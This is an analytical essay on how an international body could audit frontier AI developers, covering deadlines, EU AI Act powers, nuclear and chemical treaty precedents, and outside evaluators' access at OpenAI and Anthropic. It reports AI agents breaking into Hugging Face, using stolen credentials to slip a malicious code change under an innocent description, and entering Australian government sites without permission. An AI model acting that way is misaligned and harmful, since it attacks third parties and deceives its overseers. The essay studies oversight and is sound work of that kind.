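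Morse measured whether countries passed a law. A government can pass one to get off the list and then prosecute nobody, much as an audit firm can hold a training course that few partners attend. The listed countries may also have been ready to change already, or have lacked the influence to stay off the list. The United States has never been on it, which matters for AI because an international body would have to judge the country that hosts most of the leading developers.

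### How far this carries over to AI developers

None of these regimes isolates the effect of a private letter, because each body can also do something stronger. Bank examiners can issue orders, the PCAOB can publish its findings, and FATF can list countries. The evidence therefore supports using private findings as a first step by a body that can escalate. Private findings are most likely to change conduct when the fault is new and cheap to fix, managers have no strong reason to resist, and inspectors can check the repair themselves. The first nine-day run could meet all of these conditions.

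A deadline is necessary when the repair is costly or the fault returns. It has to bind the inspectors as well as the developer. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could have escalated at any point in 2022, and the PCAOB has sometimes taken three years to decide whether a firm met a one-year deadline. An AI body might give itself 14 days after the developer's deadline to reach a decision. If it missed that date, the finding would be released automatically once the independent reviewer had removed anything dangerous, so a developer would gain nothing by persuading the body to wait.

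A public threat works only if its audience can hurt the target. Depositors moved their money because they stood to lose it. Banks avoid countries on the grey list because dealing with them brings legal risk. A company that buys access to an AI model loses nothing when the developer runs a different, unreleased model without monitoring, so it may not care. The pressure would have to come from insurers, investors, large government customers or legislators, and it could be weaker than the banking results suggest. An auditing body could strengthen that pressure by persuading governments to buy only from developers with no overdue findings.

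Anonymous reporting is harder when a body oversees only a few developers. The PCAOB can publish statistics on 101 reports without exposing any one firm. If an AI body with six developers announced that one had missed a deadline, reporters would quickly work out which one, so the body would have almost no option between secrecy and naming the developer. The developers would also have more influence than the Big Four, and the body could not easily punish one as a warning to the others without affecting markets and, possibly, its host government's plans.

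One advantage of having only six companies to watch is that the body could keep inspectors at each of them and check every repair instead of a sample. By contrast, Silicon Valley Bank's examination team had about eight people for much of the period when the bank was growing fastest, and reached 20 only in 2021.

The largest difference is time. Twelve months suits an audit firm that has to retrain thousands of people, but a developer may release several models in that time. The deadline should be days for monitoring, though a few months may be fair for something like rebuilding a company's access controls.

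### Evidence that would settle it

An auditing body could feasibly run a randomized trial comparing private letters with and without a threat of publication. Developers would agree in advance to let the body assign each new finding at random to one of two groups. For one group, the body would send the company a letter that stayed private. For the other, it would send the same letter with a deadline, after which it would publish any fault that remained. Inspectors who did not know a finding's group would return unannounced after the deadline, and again six months later, to check whether the fault was gone. The body would exclude faults dangerous enough to need immediate action.

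The difficulty is getting enough findings. Suppose companies correct 66 percent of findings after a private letter and 80 percent when they also face publication. The trial would need about 160 findings in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Six developers with ten findings a year each would take more than five years to supply them. If the true rates were 50 and 80 percent, about 40 in each group would be enough, and the trial could finish in under a year and a half. Both sample sizes are somewhat too low because findings at the same company are not fully independent. A developer might also repair everything faster because some of its findings carried the threat of publication, which would hide part of the effect.

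Older regulators could provide useful data much sooner. The Federal Reserve could release anonymized records of how long banks took to close each finding and how often the same fault came back. Including the many banks that never failed would correct the bias towards disasters. The PCAOB could do the same for its confidential criticisms, since how often a fault recurs would be better evidence of changed conduct than the board's satisfaction.

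Canada's audit regulator published inspection reports on individual firms for the first time in March 2026, Accounting Today reported. Researchers could treat this as a natural experiment and compare restatements and repeated faults at those firms before and after the change, using firms in countries that kept their rules as a control. The first few years of results would cover a handful of large, politically connected firms that work for their own clients and answer to a national inspector. These firms resemble AI developers more than a thousand small American banks did in 1989.

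## What law or treaty can make developers and states hand over

The nine-day example assumed that the auditing body already had the logs. A real body would first have to get them, and how much it got would depend on its mandate, meaning the contract, law or treaty that sets out what it may demand and what happens to anyone who refuses. An evaluator working under a contract sees what the developer agrees to share. A regulator can require disclosure, but only within its own territory. An international body would need governments to require disclosure on its behalf, and some of them may not want it to see the evidence.

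### What an investigation needs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, set out what outsiders would need to investigate an incident like the Hugging Face breach in a post dated 28 July 2026 on its *Updates* page. According to The Decoder's summary, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved and see whether it misbehaves again in similar situations. They need to interview staff, and they need either complete transcripts of what the agents did or the test environments to reconstruct it. They also need to search the training data with classifiers, models prompted to flag a certain kind of passage, to see how often similar incidents occurred during training.

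With that access, they could find out which safeguards were on, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agents tried to deceive people or would have gone further. They could also investigate whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. For the deepest investigations, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts.

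It is easier to check whether the monitoring was on or off during the nine-day run than to check the claim that nothing went wrong. Checking that claim means reading what the model did while nobody was watching, which requires the transcripts and possibly the model itself.

METR had no legal power to make OpenAI provide evidence for its inquiry. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, about 1,300 transcripts and let them speak to staff, but limited the inquiry to one week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

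Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, rank audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the lowest level and the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

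An AAL-1 audit of a product on sale might not examine the unreleased model in the example. An AAL-2 audit would cover internal use and would probably find the gap in the monitoring records, if the records were genuine. Only audits at the top of the scale address the possibility that an employee or the model had altered them. A treaty between rivals would need something close to that level, because a government that suspects another of cheating has little reason to trust records kept by the other's companies.

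The levels measure confidence but give auditors no power to compel access. A developer can grant AAL-2 access voluntarily, but can also refuse it unless the law requires it.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union has the strongest compulsory powers over frontier models yet put into force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models in Europe. The office starts with written questions. Article 91 lets it require a provider to produce documents and any further information needed to show compliance, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

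If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to matter across the EU, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult a board of member states. Its request for access must give reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

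Article 92 mentions source code but leaves the details to later rules, which the European Commission adopted in July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under these rules, access can extend to the model's weights and the computers that host it, and inspectors can be given every level of access that the company's own employees have. They may inspect and change the system's internal state while they use the model. The company may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

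The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. This stops a developer from learning the test questions and preparing the model for them next time. But the company would then have no record of its own if it later suspected that an inspector had copied something, so both sides would have to be able to rely on the Commission's chain of custody.

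Compared with METR's list, these powers are strong on models and weaker on people:

| What METR asks for | EU power over a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Running the models involved | Yes, with access up to an employee's level |
| Complete transcripts | Probably, through requests for information or access to the hosting computers |
| Interviews with staff | No express power in Article 92 |
| Searching the training data | Not named, but employee-level access could include it |
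| Retraining with data removed | Not named |

According to Mondaq, the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems. A system here means a product built around a model, such as a chatbot, and a model that a company uses only for its own research may not be part of one. An engineer who switched off the monitoring of such a model might therefore never have to answer an inspector's questions, even if the company had to hand over the logs.

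The Act also may not cover the nine-day run, because it exempts some research and the model was unreleased. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the summer's incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. A developer would certainly contest that reading, so an international body that wanted to examine internal models would do better with a mandate that explicitly covers them.

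### The price of refusing

A developer that ignores a request, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, release of the logs would cost the developer $2 billion. If the Commission could fine the developer only once, and the developer expected the logs to become public after it handed them over, paying the fine would be cheaper than complying.

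The Commission's power to block sales changes that calculation. Before opening formal proceedings, it can keep a model off the European market if the danger is urgent and the model appears to breach the Act. If a fifth of this company's revenue came from Europe, losing that market would cost $10 billion a year. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until its maker can prove compliance might hurt more than a fine. The threat is weaker for a model that the developer never meant to sell, because the developer loses no revenue from a ban until it has a product to launch.

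### What the Commission owes in return

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to keep the information they obtain confidential. Recital 167 extends this protection beyond trade secrets to national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a tiered system in which authorities receive the most sensitive information, companies that build on a model receive less, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

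Two parts of Article 78 would matter a great deal to an international body. Officials must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. A regulator that finished its inquiry into the nine-day run could not keep the logs for three years as a deterrent unless the law made deterrence one of the purposes. The article also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. An international auditing body is not a foreign regulator, so it would probably need a new legal basis before the Commission could send it such information.

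The accused company gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents they mention, with business secrets removed. Named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can read the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not show the company what they read. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence.

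People who volunteer documents for such proceedings accept that the other side's advisers may see them. The Commission thus avoids the promise of total secrecy that halted the Lubanga trial, but it may lose some sources as a result. It has tried to keep them with a whistleblower tool that lets an engineer report and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. The Commission can receive this evidence even if the developer is unwilling to produce it.

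### Four months of questions

Before August, the Commission had to rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model built for cybersecurity work, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly.

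The new powers went to a unit of just 37 officials, according to the Croatian outlet tportal. The unit sent its first formal requests on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models already on the market, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to the Swiss report *KI-Angriffe*.

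In September, a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again in November, asking how many incidents they had had and which had occurred in Europe. It also asked how they had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

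The Act obliges developers to report serious incidents. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public heard of them. But Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that Brussels had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said this was partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack. A company cannot report what it has not noticed or hand over records it has not kept, so getting the evidence depends on a rule that makes developers log their models' actions.

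By early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies about the incidents, according to its spokesperson. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Such proceedings could increase tension with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The legal power to demand a frontier model's weights has therefore not yet been tested against a developer or host government determined to resist it.

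### California and Australia

California has a different advantage because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there, but its two 2026 laws on evaluators give no evaluator a right of entry. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Governor Gavin Newsom left that question to a group of experts, who were to recommend in November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to host embedded evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit.

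An earlier Californian law may be more useful for the nine-day run. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework included the company's promise of live monitoring, breaking that promise would be unlawful in California, even though the company wrote it itself. The penalty is trivial beside the $200 million the company gained in the worked example. But a lawsuit lets the state demand documents and testimony, which could help an auditing body more than the penalty would.

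No equivalent federal duty exists. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, complained to The Indian Express that he could not tell whether the OpenAI breach was unprecedented, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put testing requirements into federal law. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

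An Australian parliamentary committee with members from both main parties has proposed that independent auditors get access to developers' systems and report to the government the risks and incidents they find. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays an ABC News report, says developers would also have to track incidents and report them by fixed deadlines. The committee acted after OpenAI's experimental models entered Australian government websites without permission and the company took months to notice and tell the government. The government had planned to introduce a bill by the end of 2026.

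If auditors must report to the state, developers know from the start that they cannot get an auditor's silence by offering another invitation. The committee would also let developers train frontier models in Australia only if they give early access to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Few developers train their best models there, so most could easily avoid that condition.

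### Why governments share secrets

Courts can fine a company, but a state has to be persuaded to hand over evidence. Its intelligence agencies may know about a hidden data centre or a covered-up accident long before any inspector does. Governments often want to expose a rival's violation but fear revealing how they found out.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international organisation can solve this problem by receiving the intelligence in secret, checking it and acting on it without circulating it. Their main case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to make sure states do not divert material to weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from the agency, and the IAEA then began building up its ability to receive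 and protect intelligence from its members. Carnegie and Carson examined data on disclosures to the agency and on all known cases of states pursuing nuclear weapons. They found that governments shared more intelligence once the agency could better protect their secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The finding supports strong confidentiality rules, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the reform's effect, because the Cold War had just ended and the agency was acquiring new inspection methods at the same time. Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement lets well-informed states quietly influence what the organisation investigates.

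The study has a further limit when applied to AI, because the governments in it were mostly handing over secrets about others. Secure storage for confidential information might persuade Washington to tell an AI auditing body what it knows about a laboratory in Hangzhou, and Beijing to do the same for one in San Francisco, but neither government would be agreeing to give the body access to its own developers.

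Intelligence can help an inspectorate decide where to look and win its board's support, but it may not secure access, as happened with North Korea in 1993. The United States let the IAEA's governing board see satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in a closed session, and the board then demanded access to both. North Korea refused, and within weeks it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

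### The Iran file

The IAEA's Iran case lasted much longer and involved nearly every use of confidential evidence. In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents, reportedly from a laptop, that seemed to describe work on high explosives and on fitting a warhead to a missile. The agency kept the material private and asked Iran to explain it. Iran called it forged. The agency could show Iran only part of the material, because the states that had supplied the documents would not let it hand over copies.

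The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The formal case rested mainly on undeclared nuclear work that the agency's inspectors had established themselves, though the secret intelligence documents added to the suspicion. An AI body could likewise treat intelligence as a lead and base its accusations on what its own staff had verified.

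In November 2011, more than six years after the first briefing, the agency published an annex based on over a thousand pages of documents and information from more than ten countries. The agency concluded that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive device, mostly before the end of 2003. Two months later, the European Union agreed to embargo Iranian oil. The annex added to the pressure, though European governments had been tightening sanctions for years.

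Publication did not get IAEA inspectors quick access to a building at Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives. The agency asked for access in early 2012 and got samples in September 2015, after Iran reached a wider nuclear deal with six world powers. By then, satellite images had shown extensive construction work at the site. The agency's ordinary powers covered declared nuclear material, and Iran could argue for years about whether they extended to a military site. A developer could similarly dispute whether an auditor may examine an unreleased model if the auditor's mandate mentioned only models on sale.

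The agency closed the old file in December 2015, but new evidence reopened the subject. In 2018 Israel removed an archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse, and inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared. Iran stopped applying the agency's wider inspection rules in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June.

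Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack and passed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors left in early July. They returned to some sites later that year but not to the bombed enrichment plants, and the agency could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the material it most needed to check. The war is a more obvious cause of this loss than anything the agency published. But Iran's treaty obligation to admit inspectors never lapsed, so the agency lost the ability to verify the material while it still had the legal right to inspect it.

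### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains one of the strongest inspection powers states have ever accepted. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and must admit it to the site within 108 hours of its arrival. Under rules known as managed access, the host may cover equipment or shut down computers unrelated to chemical weapons.

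No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did would be publicly accusing another state, and if inspectors found nothing, it would be embarrassed and might face a challenge in return. It might also have to reveal intelligence to justify the request. Members have preferred to raise their doubts privately, and when chemical weapons killed people in Syria, international organisations set up special investigations instead.

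The design also has a timing problem for AI. The 12 hours of notice and the 108 hours of delay add up to five days. If a state complained on the third day of the nine-day run, inspectors might not reach the site until the eighth, and the developer could have turned the monitoring back on by then. Chemical agents leave traces in soil and pipes, but an unmonitored run may leave none except the logs. A challenge inspection would therefore be useful only where a separate rule required developers to keep tamper-resistant records.

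The body's own staff should probably be able to start such an inspection, since they have no embassies or trade relations to protect. Routine visits also help, because if inspectors came to every developer each month, an extra visit would not look like an accusation.

### Audit papers and the stock exchange

The United States eventually got China to open records that it had withheld on grounds of secrecy. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, must inspect Chinese firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Chinese authorities refused to allow this for years, arguing that audit papers might contain state secrets. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big audit firms for withholding papers. The affiliates risked breaking one country's law by obeying the other's. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but the PCAOB still could not carry out its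 inspections.

Congress then threatened the audited companies, which had more to lose. In December 2020, after a large accounting fraud at the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, it passed a law that would bar companies from American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row, later reduced to two. The law covered well over a hundred Chinese companies. In August 2022 China signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, read complete audit papers and interview staff. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They examined eight audits by two firms and found serious faults in seven.

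Secrecy rules helped the two sides reach a deal, because inspectors agreed to view some sensitive material without taking copies. But China could have proposed such rules at any time in the previous decade, and it agreed only after the consequences of refusing became more serious. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China let inspectors see the papers of the companies that remained. An AI arrangement built on market access would probably produce the same split. Developers would let inspectors examine commercial models but keep their most sensitive work, especially for armed forces, out of any market whose rules would expose it.

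This kind of pressure also needs a market that the other side can't easily replace. Europe's market gives it some leverage over both American and Chinese developers. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that medium-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to win safety commitments from the largest companies. Washington can push back, and it has already stopped evidence from leaving the country by blocking the British institute's early access to American models.

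### Agencies that exist on paper

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips as the incentive for countries to comply. Each country would first regulate its own developers. An International AI Agency would then check those national regimes, starting with joint evaluations of models and moving on to trial inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield argues that this is more practical than it sounds because only one to three companies handle many of the steps in making these chips, so the supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods.

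The proposal assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if that changed. It also puts the most pressure on countries that import chips. The threat of losing access would have little effect on the United States, which designs most of the leading chips and would run the system of rewards. China has been under American export controls since 2022 and has spent heavily on making its own chips.

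Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, have proposed a much harsher plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some models on the market in 2025 had already exceeded. The treaty would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

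Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Governments would find hidden chips through intelligence, power consumption records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Interviews with researchers would help enforce a ban on dangerous research. The treaty's technical body would coordinate the checks, but an executive council with the United States and China as its first members would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to keep verifying compliance independently, which the agreement would support.

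In such a system, the auditing body would have little leverage of its own. It would supply evidence to two governments that could already impose sanctions, and the draft also allows members to disrupt a forbidden project. Sealing a file for later use would make little sense, because each power joins to learn at once whether the other is cheating. Leaving the decision to states solves the problem of a timid inspectorate, but if the two powers agreed to overlook something, nobody else might have the evidence to object. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

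Uuk reports that Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI and that campaigners urged EU leaders in November to support it. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot compel them. The campaigners also want the EU to develop its own means of checking what developers declare about their computing use and test results. That might help an international body more than EU membership would, since a regulator can only share evidence it has obtained.

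### Finding out whether states would consent

The first EU decision that orders an American developer to give regulators access to a frontier model will test whether market access can be used to obtain evidence from a powerful host state. It can if the company complies and the US government merely protests. If the US government forbids the company to comply, an international body backed by a smaller market should not expect to do better. An order to a Chinese developer that sells in Europe would provide a second test, because Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement authorities without government permission.

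A trial inspection could show whether fear of exposing secrets is the main obstacle to regular inspections. The United States and China would each choose one data centre and let a mixed team answer a single agreed question, such as whether any training run in the past month had exceeded a declared size. Each host's own security experts would then work out what else the visitors could have learned. If the visitors could have learned very little else and the governments still refused regular inspections, secrecy would not have been their main concern.

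One precedent dates from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to settle an argument about whether their instruments were accurate and whether they were too intrusive. In 1990, the two governments agreed on verification rules and then ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974. The experiment wasn't the only cause, since relations were improving quickly, but it replaced a dispute about hypothetical spying with results both sides had seen.

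Carnegie and Carson's data could show whether governments gave the IAEA intelligence about their allies or only about their rivals. If they reported only on rivals, a body auditing AI developers could expect many accusations from foreign governments and very little help from the governments that know the developers best.

The most immediate evidence on this question will come from the US Congress. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework for evaluating commercial AI would be very hard to create before the United States had its own. A federal law requiring developers to give their logs to an American regulator would not oblige that regulator to share them abroad. But without such a law, the US government would be asking its companies to give foreigners logs that it does not require them to give an American regulator.

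## What AI companies have let outside evaluators see and publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both let outside evaluators work inside their offices in 2026, although no law required it. The companies chose what the evaluators could read and kept some control over what the evaluators could publish. The results are the best evidence so far of what an auditing body could achieve without government backing. METR took part in nearly all of these arrangements.

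### A pilot that any company could leave

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's first large exercise of the year, an assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report covering all four.

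The companies could not veto the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

Other terms favoured the companies. Any of them could withdraw before approving the disclosures, even after reading its private report, and readers would never learn that it had taken part. All four named companies stayed, but outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth started and left. If METR had found the nine-day run, the developer could have approved the finding, had its name removed from it or quit. The developer would therefore have chosen r, the chance of release in the deterrence condition.

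METR writes that it accepted this because its work depends on good relations with the companies, which affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and mentioned one publicly only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

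METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful editor with no ties to the companies might have made many of the same cuts. But an evaluator that avoids comparing developers gives up one of the few kinds of pressure that a body without legal powers can use. The money-laundering grey list, for example, works because it distinguishes some countries from others.

### One week in July

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The terms of the investigation were in some respects stricter than the pilot's, even though an accident gives outsiders a stronger claim to access than a routine review does.

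OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about the week from 7 to 13 July. The original plan gave the investigators two days on OpenAI's premises. When the first data was inadequate, OpenAI let them return twice to review more data and run further experiments. They could never query the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

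That ruled out rerunning the model, one of the main tests METR had recommended. The seven questions also did not cover why the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

With so little time, the investigators relied on AI to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under an innocent-sounding description. The model that summarised the transcript did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the omission was deliberate. It estimated that the work used about $400,000 of AI at list prices, all at OpenAI's expense. For a single inquiry, an auditing body would need that much computing of its own, and preferably a model from a company other than the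 one it is auditing.

Critics said such an inquiry should not be called independent. OpenAI could redact the findings and decline to invite the same investigators again, yet it still got credit for giving them access. Some critics wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The criticism of the terms is fair, and the investigators themselves acknowledged most of the limits. OpenAI did extend the visit when asked, and locking away a model that had just attacked another company is a reasonable precaution. But it could have let the investigators test the model on an isolated machine.

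California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that count is right, the inquiry left out 79 incidents, and the outside investigators saw only one week of the one it covered.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

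In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators were already worried that the leading developers had too much influence over independent reviews, because the developers restricted publication and controlled access to sensitive information.

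On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that some of its safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* sets out three tiers:

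| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (for example SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must approve |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed |
| Highest (METR only) | Close to an employee's | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |

Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors. It encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

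Exceptions cover customer data, lawyer–client privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) states that employees are not allowed to share these with METR, while UA.News states that Anthropic may remove them from METR's reports. The difference matters because METR can object when Anthropic deletes something it has read, but may never notice that a document was withheld.

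The logs of the nine-day run would not obviously fall under any of the exceptions, but the company's own inquiry into the run might, because a developer that expects a lawsuit often asks its lawyers to lead the inquiry. The fullest account of who approved the run could then be privileged.

METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic still decides what to redact, so this is a weaker check than an independent reviewer. But it gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, since METR can tell readers that the company removed something without good reason.

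Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Its lowest tier does not meet the last condition. There is some excuse in SecureBio's case, because a careless report on biological risks could help someone make a weapon. But that risk would justify only removing the dangerous passages, not a veto over the whole report.

### Approved colleagues at OpenAI

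On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will make two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. According to ITPro, this work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

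The terms for Apollo are the best documented. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, and will list the questions it could not assess.

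OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

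If an engineer on the approved list mentioned informally that the monitoring was off for nine days, Apollo would ask OpenAI to confirm it or look for the gap in the monitoring records, and could probably publish the finding if the records showed it. If an engineer who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A potential whistleblower would therefore have to speak with the company's knowledge. A company can reasonably want to know which of its secrets have been passed on, but the rule prevents assessors from hearing testimony in confidence, which is the kind that logs are least able to replace.

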